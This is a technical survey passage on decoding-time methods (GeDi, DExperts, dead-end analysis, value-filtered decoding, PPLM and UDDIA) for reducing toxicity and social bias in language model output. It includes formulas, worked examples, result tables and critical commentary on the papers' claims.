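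Suppose non-toxic states average 2 along the toxicity direction and toxic ones average −2. Projection sets this value to 0 for every state, including those of polite texts. Singh and colleagues instead add the difference between the averages to the toxic states only, so a toxic state at −1 moves to 3 and the polite ones don't move. They prove that this shift is the smallest linear change to the toxic states that makes the two averages equal. *MidSteer* (2026) describes erasing a concept and switching it to its opposite within one framework. Erasing makes the covariance between the state and the concept zero, while switching reverses its sign. SASA favours tokens that lead to states further from the toxic side, without altering the states themselves.

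The two approaches can therefore leave different problems. If 20% of texts about one group and 10% of those about another were insulting, a projection that worked perfectly might bring both to 15%, which would treat the groups equally without reducing toxicity overall. A method like SASA might bring them to 2% and 1%, but the first group would still get twice as many insults.

An experiment with Llama 2 and prompts about American actors and actresses had a similar result. SASA reduced average maximum toxicity from 0.213 to 0.023 for the men and from 0.243 to 0.027 for the women. The absolute gap shrank from 0.030 to 0.004, and Ko and colleagues conclude that SASA mitigates gender bias well. But the women's score went from 14% higher than the men's to 17% higher.

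## Guidance from a second model

A-INLP and SASA both detect gender or toxicity in the hidden states of the model that writes the text. A developer can also train a second model, usually a much smaller one, and use its predictions to change the main model's next-token distribution. Researchers have trained such models to estimate whether the text so far is toxic, compare how toxic and harmless comments would continue, and predict how an unfinished text will end.

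### Classifying every possible next token

Guiding generation with an ordinary classifier would be slow, because the classifier would have to score the text's toxicity once for each of GPT-2's 50,000 possible next tokens. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by using a language model as the classifier.

GeDi's helper learns to write toxic comments after one label and non-toxic comments after another. One forward pass with each label therefore gives the probability of every next token in both kinds of text. Bayes' rule converts these into the probability that the text, including the candidate token, belongs to class $c$:

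$$P(c\mid x_{1:t})=\frac{P(c)\,P(x_{1:t}\mid c)^{1/t}}{\sum_{c'}P(c')\,P(x_{1:t}\mid c')^{1/t}}$$

Here $x_{1:t}$ is the text of $t$ tokens and $P(c)$ is the assumed share of each class, normally one half. The exponent $1/t$, an addition to Bayes' rule, averages the evidence over the tokens. Without it, the probability for a long text would soon be close to 0 or 1. The full formula also has a learned scaling factor, omitted here.

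GeDi then reweights the main model's distribution:

$$P_w(x_t)\propto P_{LM}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;P(\text{non-toxic}\mid x_{1:t})^{\omega}$$

where $\omega$ sets the strength. Suppose the tenth token of a text can be only "kind" or "stupid", to which the main model gives 38% and 62%, and the first nine tokens are equally likely with either label. If "kind" is three times as likely with the non-toxic label and "stupid" nine times as likely with the toxic one, the probabilities of the non-toxic class are 0.53 and 0.45. That is a small difference, but Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), who tested GeDi against their own method in *DExperts*, used $\omega=30$. This divides the odds of "stupid" by about 160 and reduces its probability to 1%.

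The effect of a single token shrinks as the text grows. If the same choice came up at the hundredth token, the two class probabilities would be almost equal and "stupid" would keep a probability of 50%.

GeDi also filters the vocabulary. It discards the tokens most likely to be toxic, but keeps every token whose probability of being non-toxic is above a set level, because such tokens are almost certainly harmless.

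Krause and colleagues trained the helper on comments with toxicity labels, released by Jigsaw. They combined the usual language modelling loss with a term that rewards the helper for telling the classes apart, much as in the later training of contrastive prefixes. A helper with 345 million parameters was enough to guide GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion. Human raters found the guided text less toxic than plain GPT-2 XL's, with no loss of linguistic quality. The helper must split text into the same tokens as the main model because the software combines their probabilities token by token.

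### An expert and an anti-expert

DExperts leaves out the classification and compares two helpers directly. The expert is a GPT-2 model that Liu and colleagues trained further on non-toxic comments, and the anti-expert is one that they trained on toxic comments. At each step, the software shifts the main model's logits $u$ by the difference between the helpers' logits:

$$u'=u+\alpha\,(u^+-u^-)$$

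This is the same as multiplying each token's probability by $(P^+/P^-)^\alpha$ and rescaling. With $\alpha=2$, the choice between "kind" and "stupid" could look like this:

| Token | Main model | Expert | Anti-expert | New logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8 |
| stupid | 1.5 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 − 2 × 1.8 = −2.1 |

The probability of "stupid" falls from 0.62 to about 0.02. Where the expert and the anti-expert give a token the same logit, the formula does not change the main model's logit.

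The method can also act on words that no blocklist would contain. Liu and colleagues give the example "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The anti-expert gives "her" more weight than "his", and the difference between the expert and the anti-expert makes a violent continuation less likely before any offensive word appears.

A ratio of two small probabilities can be very unreliable. If a nonsensical token had a probability of 0.00001 under the expert and 0.0000001 under the anti-expert, the formula would multiply its probability by 10,000. Liu and colleagues therefore apply nucleus sampling to the main model's distribution first, so that the expert and anti-expert can reweight the remaining tokens but can't restore the unlikely ones that were removed.

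They took their data from the same collection of online comments that Ko and colleagues later used for SASA. Their threshold for toxicity was stricter: at least half of the annotators had to have called a comment toxic. This left 160,000 toxic comments alongside the 1.4 million non-toxic ones. The main model was GPT-2 Large, and the helpers had 124, 355 or 774 million parameters. Training took about three hours on one graphics card for the smallest pair and about sixteen for the largest.

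The main test used 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with the usual 25 continuations for each. The last column shows the number of distinct three-word sequences relative to text length, so a lower figure means more repetition among the continuations.

| Method | Avg. max. toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.85 |
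| Non-toxic expert on its own | 0.485 | 46.4% | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| Training on clean text | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, 124M helpers | 0.302 | 11.8% | 38.2 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, 355M helpers | 0.307 | 12.5% | 32.5 | 0.84 |
| DExperts, 774M helpers | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |

On its own, the non-toxic expert barely reduces toxicity. Its perplexity is also high, probably because it has learned to generate online comments and the prompts come from ordinary web pages. It becomes useful when combined with the anti-expert, which has learned the same style. Subtracting one from the other cancels most of what they share and leaves mainly the difference in toxicity.

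The row without an expert supports this explanation. The main model takes the expert's place in that row, so the formula becomes $u'=(1+\alpha)u-\alpha u^-$. Toxicity still falls below GeDi's level, and a developer needs only toxic comments for training. But the subtraction penalizes everything that distinguishes online comments from other web text, and both perplexity and variety get worse.

In a separate experiment on sentiment, removing the expert hurt performance far more. Liu and colleagues collected 2,500 prompts that GPT-2 had continued negatively in all 25 attempts. With helpers trained on positive and negative film reviews, DExperts continued them positively 36% of the time, compared with 27% for GeDi. With only a negative anti-expert, it did so 4% of the time. Steering away from negative text evidently does little to steer a model toward positive text. Avoiding toxicity is easier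 in this respect because most of the alternatives are non-toxic.

Small helpers worked about as well as large ones. The 124-million-parameter pair had the lowest toxicity in the table, although its perplexity was about six points higher than that of the larger pairs. DExperts reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level with only about 650 comments for each helper and three minutes of training. A developer could therefore make an anti-expert for a particular kind of abuse without collecting a large corpus. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the same technique could also produce hateful text, and this requires only a negative $\alpha$.

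The DExperts paper concludes that directly combining the distributions steers text more effectively than using them to estimate a class. The evidence favours DExperts, but the comparison has some weaknesses. The paper ran GeDi with the helper and settings that GeDi's developers had published, so the two methods used different training data. Those settings penalise repeated words, which may account for part of GeDi's high perplexity. The paper also chose $\alpha$ for DExperts after looking at the trade-off between toxicity and fluency, but tested GeDi at only one strength.

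People also compared 960 pairs of continuations, with three raters for each pair. They rated DExperts less toxic than plain GPT-2 10% more often than the reverse, and equally fluent despite its higher perplexity. The 10% seems small next to the fall in toxicity probability from 52% to 13% because each pair held one random continuation from each method, and most continuations are harmless. Toxicity probability depends on the worst of 25 continuations.

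DExperts needs only the main model's output, so Liu and colleagues could also apply it to GPT-3 Ada, which they could reach only through OpenAI's paid API. The API returned the 100 most probable tokens at each step, and DExperts reweighted them. Toxicity probability fell from 51.5% to 11.1%. This worked because GPT-3 uses the same vocabulary as GPT-2. A model with a different vocabulary would need helpers that share it. Both GeDi and DExperts also run their helpers at every token, which takes extra time and memory.

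### Predicting a toxic ending

A text can be heading for an insult before it contains one, as the masking example with "You are a complete" showed. The helpers in GeDi and DExperts can detect some of these openings because they were trained on whole comments that people had labelled. If comments that begin this way usually end in an insult, the helpers associate the opening itself with toxic text. But this predicts how online commenters would continue the text, and the main model may continue it differently.

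In *Systematic Rectification of Language Models via Dead-end Analysis*, Cao, Fatemi and colleagues (2023) penalize each token in proportion to the risk that the finished text will be toxic. They start from a theory in reinforcement learning, where a program learns which actions lead to rewards. A dead end is a situation from which every path leads to a bad outcome. If an action leads to a dead end with probability $\lambda$, the theory caps the action's probability at $1-\lambda$. In text generation, a token with a 90% risk of a toxic ending could have a probability of at most 10%, however strongly the main model favoured it.

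Hardly any text is strictly a dead end, because almost any opening can still have a polite ending. Cao and colleagues therefore extended the theory to uncertain outcomes. They train a separate, much smaller model to estimate the risk of each next token. Like DExperts, the method needs only the main model's token probabilities and works with any model with the same vocabulary. Cao and colleagues report that it reduced toxicity and improved language quality compared with both the unmodified models, including GPT-3, and other detoxification methods.

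### Filtering tokens by their value

A method that prevents harm can also change far more text than necessary. If nine out of ten answers would have been safe anyway, changing those nine can only make them less helpful or less natural. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, designed a filter that limits such needless changes. They apply it to chatbots and treat criminal advice and sexual content as unsafe, as well as insults.

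The filter uses the value of an unfinished answer, which is the probability that the answer will be safe if the main model writes the rest without interference:

$$V_t=P(\text{safe}\mid \text{prompt},\,y_{1:t})$$

At each step, it blocks every token that would bring the value below a threshold $c$. Einbinder and colleagues derive the rule by looking for the distribution $q$ that is closest to the main model's distribution $\pi$, as measured by KL divergence, and gives these tokens a probability of zero. Let $Z_c$ be the total probability of the tokens that pass, and let

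$$\pi_c(y)=\begin{cases}\pi(y)/Z_c & \text{if } V(y)\ge c\\ 0 & \text{if } V(y)<c\end{cases}$$

where $V(y)$ is the value after adding token $y$. On the tokens that pass, $\pi=Z_c\,\pi_c$, so for every permitted $q$

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_c)+\log\frac{1}{Z_c}$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when $q=\pi_c$. The solution is therefore a mask like the one for a blocklist, except that the forbidden tokens change with the text.

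In the masking example, if we count texts without banned words as safe, "You are a complete" has a value of 0.1 and "I don't agree" a value of 1. Unlike a blocklist, the filter with $c=0.5$ blocks the hostile opening at the start.

If the values are exact, the filter can't make answers less safe on average. The value of the current text is the average of the values after each possible next token, weighted by that token's probability. Removing the tokens with the lowest values raises that average. Einbinder and colleagues prove the result for every prompt by applying this argument from the end of the answer back to the beginning.

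### A bound on needless interventions

The filter also blocks some harmless text. In the same example, it blocks the opening "You are a complete" and so changes the 47% of clean texts that start with it.

Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit on this share. Let $p$ be the probability that the main model answers a given prompt safely. They follow the quantity

$$S_t=\frac{1-V_t}{V_t}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{P(y_{1:t}\mid\text{unsafe})}{P(y_{1:t}\mid\text{safe})}$$

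The left side divides the current odds of an unsafe ending by the odds at the start. By Bayes' rule, this equals the ratio on the right, which compares how often unsafe and safe answers begin with the text so far. $S_t$ starts at 1 and can't be negative.

Now consider only the answers that turn out safe. The next token $y$ multiplies $S_t$ by its probability in unsafe answers divided by its probability in safe ones, so the average of $S_{t+1}$ is

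$$\sum_y P(y\mid\text{safe})\,S_t\,\frac{P(y\mid\text{unsafe})}{P(y\mid\text{safe})}=S_t\sum_y P(y\mid\text{unsafe})=S_t$$

All probabilities here are conditional on the text so far. Among safe answers, $S_t$ behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with one dollar and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in $k$ chance of ever reaching $k$ dollars.

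The value drops below $c$ exactly when $S_t$ exceeds $\frac{1-c}{c}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$. Using this number as $k$ gives

$$P(V_t<c\text{ at some point}\mid\text{safe})\le\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

For a prompt that the model answers safely 90% of the time, a threshold of 0.3 would change at most 4.8% of the safe answers. The limit rises to 11% at a threshold of 0.5 and 44% at 0.8. For a whole set of prompts, the limit is the average of the per-prompt limits over all the safe answers.

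The bound is informative only if $c$ is below $p$. In the masking example, $p$ is 0.19 and $c$ is 0.5, so the formula gives a limit above 400%. The guarantee is therefore strongest for prompts that rarely cause trouble, and those are also the prompts where a needless change would be most annoying.

### From exact values to a trained classifier

The exact value of an unfinished answer is unknown, so a classifier has to estimate it, and the proof doesn't hold for estimates. Einbinder and colleagues restore the guarantee by calibrating the threshold on safe answers from the unmodified model. They record the lowest estimated value each answer reaches. With 99 such answers and a target of 10%, they would set $c$ to the tenth-lowest of these minimums. If a new safe answer comes from the same distribution, its minimum is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 10%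 chance of falling below the threshold.

The guarantee holds even with a bad classifier, but then the filter may do very little. If a classifier often gives safe answers low values, calibration has to lower the threshold so far that many unsafe answers pass too. The guarantee assumes that future prompts resemble those in the calibration set, and it limits only unnecessary changes, not the number of unsafe answers that remain.

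The classifier is a three-layer network with about 34 million parameters, under 1% of the size of the main model, Mistral 7B Instruct. It reads Mistral's hidden states instead of tokens, so the two don't need to share a vocabulary. But it works only with the model whose hidden states it was trained on. It also needs access to those states, so a developer couldn't use it through an interface that returns only token probabilities, like the one Liu and colleagues used with GPT-3.

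The training prompts came from three public collections, HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. Mistral generated 16 or 24 answers to each of 5,000 prompts per collection. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and the classifier learned to predict that label at every token. Using only its scores from the first quarter of each answer, it ranked a random safe answer above a random unsafe one about 95% of the time in all three collections. Some of this success may come from recognising dangerous prompts. The filter has to distinguish between different next tokens after the same prompt, which is harder, and the ranking figure doesn't measure that separately.

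During generation, the software draws a token from Mistral's distribution and keeps it if its estimated value is at least $c$. Otherwise it draws up to 39 more and takes the first that passes. If all 40 fail, it takes the one with the highest estimated value, even though that value is below $c$. The method never replaces earlier tokens.

### Safety, helpfulness and closeness to the original

Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with three methods that also use values. Controlled decoding multiplies each candidate's probability by an exponential function of its value, the same kind of reweighting as in SASA. CARDS accepts or rejects candidates at random, but is more likely to accept those with high values. ARGS adds a multiple of the value to the probability and always takes the candidate with the highest total.

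The researchers tested each method at five strengths on 500 prompts from each collection. They used Llama 3.1 to judge whether the answers were safe and helpful, and a sentence-embedding model to measure how similar they were to Mistral's original answers.

| Collection | Helpfulness at a given level of safety | Closeness to Mistral's original answers |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Filter best | Filter clearly closest |
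| BeaverTails | Filter best | Filter clearly closest |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No advantage | Filter clearly closest |

On HH-RLHF, Einbinder and colleagues also compared results for prompts whose original answers were safe with results for those whose answers were unsafe. The filter's advantage came from the safe answers, which the other methods changed more often and sometimes made worse. It did about as well as the other methods on the unsafe answers. The share of safe answers that the filter changed stayed close to the target in all three collections. The filter ran at about the same speed as CARDS and ARGS, and faster than controlled decoding.

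The similarity scores may partly reflect how the methods choose tokens. The filter keeps Mistral's first draw unless its value is too low, so an answer with no rejected tokens can stay the same. ARGS always takes the top candidate, so its text would probably differ from a randomly drawn answer even if all candidates were equally safe. The filter's strongest setting also allowed changes to 85% of safe answers, so it was no longer very selective.

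The helpfulness scores measure whether the chatbot did what the user asked, even when the request was criminal. Under the judge's instructions, any refusal was unhelpful and any useful answer to a criminal request was helpful. If someone asked how to carjack a driver, advice on avoiding carjackers would count as unhelpful. A safer chatbot therefore almost has to score lower on such requests.

Llama 3.1 also supplied the safety labels for training the classifier, so the filter may have learned the judge's particular preferences. One of these resembles a blocklist, since the judge had to label any answer containing a slur unsafe, even one that only explained why the word was offensive. All the methods in the test used values, which makes the comparison fairer, but the gains in safety might be smaller with another judge.

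Whether a hard threshold is better than gradual reweighting depends partly on where the classifier makes mistakes. Einbinder and colleagues prove that if estimated values are off by at most $\eta$, reweighting by $e^{\lambda V}$ can move up to $\tanh(\lambda\eta/2)$ of the probability to the wrong tokens. With $\lambda=10$ and $\eta=0.1$, that is 46%. A hard threshold makes no mistakes if every token's true value is further than $\eta$ from the threshold. But a tiny error can remove a token with 60% probability if its value is just above the threshold, whereas reweighting would hardly change that token's probability.

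## Updating the model while it writes, from PPLM to UDDIA

GeDi, DExperts and the value filter all act on the next-token distribution after the main model has computed it. A classifier can also supply a gradient, which shows how to change the model's internal values so that the text scores as less toxic. PPLM, introduced in *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), applies this gradient to the cache of keys and values at every token. UDDIA instead applies a gradient to a few of the model's parameters, and covers both toxicity and social bias.

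### Changing the cache at every token

The model's next prediction depends on earlier tokens only through the cache, so PPLM can steer the text by changing the cache alone. To reduce toxicity, it does the following at each token:

1. Run the model and compute the next-token distribution.
2. Average the embeddings of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and run the model on the result as if it were the next token. A gradient can't pass through a random draw, and the average gets around this.
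3. Average the hidden states of the whole text. A linear classifier uses this average to estimate the probability $p(a\mid x)$ that the text is non-toxic.
4. Change the cache $H$ in the direction that raises this probability.
5. Repeat these steps until the cache has changed ten times, then run the model with the new cache and draw the token.

With $\Delta H$ for the total change so far, one update is

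$$\Delta H\leftarrow\Delta H+\alpha\,\frac{\nabla\log p(a\mid H+\Delta H)}{\lVert\nabla\log p(a\mid H+\Delta H)\rVert^{\gamma}}$$

For toxicity, Dathathri and colleagues set the step size $\alpha$ to 0.02 and $\gamma$ to 1, so every step has the same length. Suppose a layer's cache held only the numbers 1.0 and 0.5, and the gradient pointed along (0.6, −0.8) at every step. Ten steps would change the cache to 1.12 and 0.34.

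The classifier has only about a thousand parameters per attribute and was trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments. The training text doesn't have to resemble the model's output. *Taming the Beast* (2021), which used PPLM to control DialoGPT, notes that its classifiers could be trained on sentences that weren't conversational replies.

Without limits, the updates soon produce text that scores well on the classifier but makes no sense. PPLM therefore adds a gradient term that penalises KL divergence from the original next-token distribution. It also samples each token from a distribution proportional to $\tilde p^{\,0.9}p^{\,0.1}$, where $\tilde p$ is the modified distribution and $p$ is the original. If the modified model gave a nonsensical token a probability of 5% and the original gave it one in a hundred million, this combination would reduce it to about 1%.

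These safeguards don't help if the steps are too large. When the researchers steered GPT-2 towards science with a list of scientific words, a step size of 0.03 produced a paragraph about researchers studying potatoes, while 0.1 produced the word "experiment" over and over. In other samples, stopping the updates after the first 20 tokens largely prevented such loops.

In PPLM's detoxification test, four volunteers labelled 50 texts per prompt. With adversarial triggers that other researchers had designed to provoke racist output, PPLM cut the share of toxic texts from 63.6% to 4.6%. With three ordinary prompts, each naming an ethnic or religious group, the number of toxic texts fell only from 15 to 10 out of 150, which could be due to chance. For one of the three groups, the number rose from 4 to 5.

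### Why the updates are slow

A backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. Ten updates per token therefore take at least as much computation as 30 forward passes, not counting the extra pass for the averaged embedding. The updates can't run in parallel, because each starts from the cache that the previous one produced. Each update has to compute gradients back through every layer, and when PPLM uses a classifier, it updates the keys and values of the entire text so far. These updates are the main reason PPLM was so slow in the experiment by Gehman and colleagues.

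Drawing more texts may be a better use of this computation. In one experiment, people judged that 19.3% of GPT-2's texts had the desired sentiment. Updating the cache raised this to 39.6%, while drawing ten texts without updates and keeping the one the classifier scored highest raised it to 41.5%. Doing both raised it to 73.7%. Ranking texts this way helped much less with topics, raising the share on topic from 11.1% to 15.8%, while updates raised it to 46.9%. This is because few texts are about a given topic by chance. Toxicity is more like sentiment, since most continuations of an ordinary prompt are harmless, but the detoxification test didn't include ranking.

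*Harnessing the Plug-and-Play Controller by Prompting* (2024) changes fewer values. It puts a trainable prefix before the text and applies the classifier's gradient to this prefix instead of the text's hidden states. It still needs gradients during generation.

### Mutual information as a common objective

UDDIA's objective is to minimise the mutual information between the next token and an attribute such as gender or toxicity. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. If a model used "doctor" and "nurse" equally often for men and women, the choice of word would reveal nothing about gender, and the mutual information would be zero. For a token $x$ and an attribute $a$ it is

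$$I(x;a)=\sum_a p(a)\sum_x p(x\mid a)\log\frac{p(x\mid a)}{p(x)}$$

Computing $p(x\mid a)$ directly would take a separate language model for each group. But Bayes' rule says that $p(x\mid a)/p(x)=p(a\mid x)/p(a)$, so a classifier is enough:

$$L_t=\sum_x p_\theta(x)\sum_a p_\omega(a\mid x)\log\frac{p_\omega(a\mid x)}{p(a)}$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model's next-token distribution, $p_\omega$ is the classifier, and $p(a)$ is a prior that the developer chooses.

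In their Lemma 1, Yang and colleagues show what this objective amounts to. For an attribute with two values and prior probabilities $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, minimising $L_t$ is equivalent to minimising

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\left[p(x\mid a{=}0)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\right]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\left[p(x\mid a{=}1)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\right]$$

This follows from the definition of mutual information, because its inner sum is a KL divergence. To find the best $p_\theta$, let $m(x)=\alpha\,p(x\mid a{=}0)+(1-\alpha)\,p(x\mid a{=}1)$. The expression equals $\mathrm{KL}[m\,\|\,p_\theta]$ plus a term that doesn't depend on $p_\theta$, so it is smallest when $p_\theta=m$. The ideal model is thus a mixture of the distributions for the two values of $a$, weighted by the prior.

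With a uniform prior, the mixture gives a word the same probability for every group. If texts about men used "doctor" rather than "nurse" 80% of the time and texts about women did so 20% of the time, the mixture would give "doctor" a probability of 50% for both. With a prior near zero on "toxic", the mixture is almost entirely the non-toxic distribution. If "idiot" had a probability of 60% in toxic text and 2% in non-toxic text, a prior of 1% on "toxic" would give it a probability of 2.6%.

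### What the algorithm minimises

This interpretation holds only if the distributions for the two values stay fixed while the model changes. The algorithm keeps the classifier fixed instead, and then the loss becomes

$$L_t=\sum_x p_\theta(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\left[p_\omega(a\mid x)\,\|\,p(a)\right]$$

which is the average of a fixed penalty for each token. Suppose the classifier associates "doctor" with men at 80%, "nurse" with women at 80%, and "teacher" with both equally. With a uniform prior, the penalties are 0.19, 0.19 and 0. Moving probability from "doctor" to "nurse" doesn't change the loss, while moving it from either word to "teacher" lowers it. The loss therefore discourages gendered words instead of balancing them.

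Pronouns would get the largest penalties. If the classifier were 99% sure that "he" is male, the penalty would be 0.64. As with A-INLP, this could interfere with words that have to reveal gender. In one of UDDIA's published samples, a man worked as "a waitress at a bar", and another describes a man as a "pregnant woman with a child". Yang and colleagues present these as anti-stereotypical, but the second looks more like incoherence.

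For toxicity, the fixed penalties work as the developer intends. With a prior of 1%, a token that the classifier rates 90% likely to be toxic has a penalty of 3.8, compared with 0.14 for one rated 10% likely.

### Adding the context

$L_t$ looks at each token in isolation, much as vocabulary shift does. To take account of context, the full objective is $I(x_t;a\mid c_t)$, the mutual information given the context $c_t$, which consists of the prompt and the text so far. The chain rule for mutual information splits it into

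$$I(x_t;a\mid c_t)=I(x_t;a)-I(x_t;c_t)+I(x_t;c_t\mid a)$$

$L_t$ covers the first term. For the other two, Yang and colleagues assume a single given context, drop what they treat as constant, and arrive at

$$L_c=\sum_{x_t}p_\theta(x_t\mid c_t)\,\mathrm{KL}\left[p_\omega(a\mid x_t,c_t)\,\|\,p_\omega(a\mid x_t)\right]$$

The KL divergence compares the classifier's prediction for the token in context with its prediction for the token alone. According to the paper, the term mainly makes tokens that express the attribute regardless of context less likely, and leaves other tokens unchanged to keep the text coherent.

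The formula seems to do the opposite. If the context doesn't change the predicted probabilities, the KL divergence is zero, and so is the penalty. Suppose "nurse" is rated 80% female by itself, still 80% after "The woman worked as a", but 50% after "The man worked as a". The penalty on "nurse" would be 0 for the woman and 0.22 for the man, so the context term would strengthen the stereotype in this example. The ablations, which remove one component at a time, can test whether the term helps in practice.

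### Word embeddings as a bias classifier

No ready-made classifier can say how strongly a token suggests a particular gender or race, so UDDIA builds one from the model's word embeddings. The researchers listed seed words for each group and ran principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They took the main direction $v_k$ for each group $k$ and compared every token with it:

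$$p_\omega(a=k\mid x)=\frac{\exp\left(\cos(v_k,e_x)/\beta\right)}{\sum_{j}\exp\left(\cos(v_j,e_x)/\beta\right)}$$

If a token has a cosine similarity of 0.25 with the female direction and 0.10 with the male one, the classifier gives it an 82% probability of being female when $\beta=0.1$, the setting for gender. With $\beta=0.05$, the setting for race, the same difference would give 95%. To classify a token in context, the classifier averages the embeddings of the whole text.

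This takes little time and needs no labelled data, but it is imprecise. Standard PCA first subtracts the average of the vectors. If the software does this with "man", "boy" and "king", it removes much of what the words have in common, and the main direction may reflect age or rank more than gender. As in SalienSimTop-k, averaging loses the word order, so "the man hired the woman" and "the woman hired the man" look the same. In a text of 20 tokens, the newest token contributes only a twentieth of the average.

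Another problem is that some of the seed words for race have other meanings. They include the colours "black", "white" and "yellow", and first names such as "Jasmine" and "Frank", which are also ordinary words. UDDIA could therefore treat a sentence about white paint as one about White people. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that names give a relatively weak signal. On simple prompts, UDDIA narrowed the regard gap by 36% for gender but only 22% for race.

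### Tuning only the bias terms

A typical transformer layer multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant vector, $y=Wx+b$. The vector $b$ is called a bias term, which has nothing to do with social bias. UDDIA changes only these vectors, which make up less than 0.1% of the parameters in the smallest GPT-2. A change in $b$ shifts the layer's output by the same amount for every input, so most of what the model has learned stays intact. UDDIA restores the original values before each new prompt when it reduces social bias, and at every token when it reduces toxicity.

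For bias, UDDIA doesn't intervene at every token. It first estimates what the next-token distribution would be for each group:

$$p(x\mid a=k)\approx\frac{p_\omega(a=k\mid x)\,\hat p(x)}{p(a=k)}$$

where $\hat p(x)$ is how often the token occurs in a large body of text. It then measures the Hellinger distance from the model's actual distribution to each of these estimates. If the distances for the two groups differ by more than a threshold, it tunes the bias terms in all layers until the difference is small enough. The threshold was 0.12 for gender and 0.015 for race.

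Suppose "doctor" and "nurse" are the only options and equally common in general, with the same classifier scores as before. The estimated distribution is then 80% "doctor" and 20% "nurse" for men, and the reverse for women. If the model gives "doctor" a probability of 70%, the distances are 0.08 and 0.37, and the difference of 0.29 is large enough to trigger an intervention. The difference would fall below 0.12 if the probability of "doctor" dropped to about 58%.

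However, $L_t$ measures neutrality, not the balance between the groups that the threshold measures. It gives "doctor" and "nurse" the same penalty, so it doesn't push the model towards 58%. It would help only if probability could shift from both words to a neutral one such as "teacher".

### Replaying the text when it becomes unnatural

For toxicity, UDDIA uses PPLM's classifier, which works on hidden states. Its gradient has to pass back through the model's layers, so tuning all of them would be slow. UDDIA therefore tunes only the upper layers, updates them once per token instead of ten times, and drops PPLM's KL term. To keep the text fluent, it relies on a procedure called redo:

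1. Write the whole continuation while tuning the bias terms in the upper half of the layers, which means 18 of the 36 in GPT-2 Large.
2. Compute the perplexity of the result under the original model.
3. If it is below a threshold, return the text. Otherwise write the continuation again with three fewer tuned layers.
4. If the attempt with three tuned layers also fails, return the text with the lowest perplexity.

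For example, if the threshold were 30 and the attempts with 18, 15 and 12 layers had perplexities of 52, 38 and 27, UDDIA would return the third. It never needs more than six attempts, and the later ones are faster because the gradient passes through fewer layers. Replaying at most doubled the average time per token.

The procedure checks only fluency. If a prompt makes it hard to write text that is both fluent and harmless, UDDIA updates fewer and fewer layers, so its protection is weakest for prompts where it may matter most.

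Using PPLM's classifier also weakens the claim of a single objective. For toxicity, UDDIA minimises PPLM's loss rather than the mutual information. Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting update also lowers $L_c$, but only under certain conditions, including that the gradients for fluency and toxicity point in sufficiently opposite directions. The proof also treats the classifier's output for a single token as a constant and leaves out $L_t$.

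### Ablations with and without replay

Yang and colleagues tested the replay procedure on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with five continuations each and a perplexity threshold of 30. They also tried an alternative that updates the model only when the classifier's toxicity estimate exceeds a threshold.

| Version | Avg. max. toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
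| With replay | 20.1% | 4.3% | 22.4 |
| Without replay | 20.5% | 4.0% | 47.1 |
| Updates only above a toxicity threshold | 29.8% | 14.3% | 37.6 |

Replay halved the perplexity and had almost no effect on toxicity. The toxicity probabilities are low partly because each prompt had only five continuations. If every prompt carried the same risk, a probability of 4.3% with five continuations would correspond to about 20% with the usual 25, close to the 18.9% in the main test.

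Updating at every token worked better than updating selectively. Yang and colleagues suggest one reason is that toxic content can span many tokens, so updating only after the classifier detects toxicity may be too late. The classifier's estimates may also be too inaccurate for a fixed threshold.

Without replay, the software tunes the same number of layers for every text. Tuning 18 layers removed the most toxicity but damaged fluency, while tuning only a few preserved fluency but left more toxicity. Replay lets the software adjust the number of layers for each text.

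In the main test, UDDIA's perplexity was even lower than plain GPT-2's. Yang and colleagues suggest that the toxicity gradient may also make text more natural, but the ablation points to a simpler explanation. The gradient alone produces text with high perplexity, and replay then rejects the worst of it. Plain GPT-2 had no replay, so a fairer comparison would let it write up to six continuations under the same threshold.

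A test on existing text, where replay can't operate, supports this. Tuning the upper half of the layers raised GPT-2 Large's perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 22.8 to 1,580. The updates evidently alter the distribution a great deal, even though they change few parameters.

The threshold controls the balance between fluency and toxicity. Lowering it from 40 to 30 reduced perplexity from 26.9 to 22.6 and raised the toxicity probability from 17.2% to 18.9%. These results contradict a statement in the paper that a higher threshold lowers perplexity.

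### Ablations for gender bias

The bias ablations used the smallest GPT-2 and simple prompts such as "The woman had a job as". The plain model's gap is larger here than the 3.74 in the earlier baseline table, which also included more varied prompts.

| Version | Regard gap | Sentiment gap | Hellinger distance × 100 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 5.57 | 2.89 | 16.14 | 10.77 |
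| UDDIA, all 12 layers | 3.54 | 0.79 | 8.93 | 12.27 |
| Top 6 layers | 4.09 | 0.04 | 10.80 | 13.71 |
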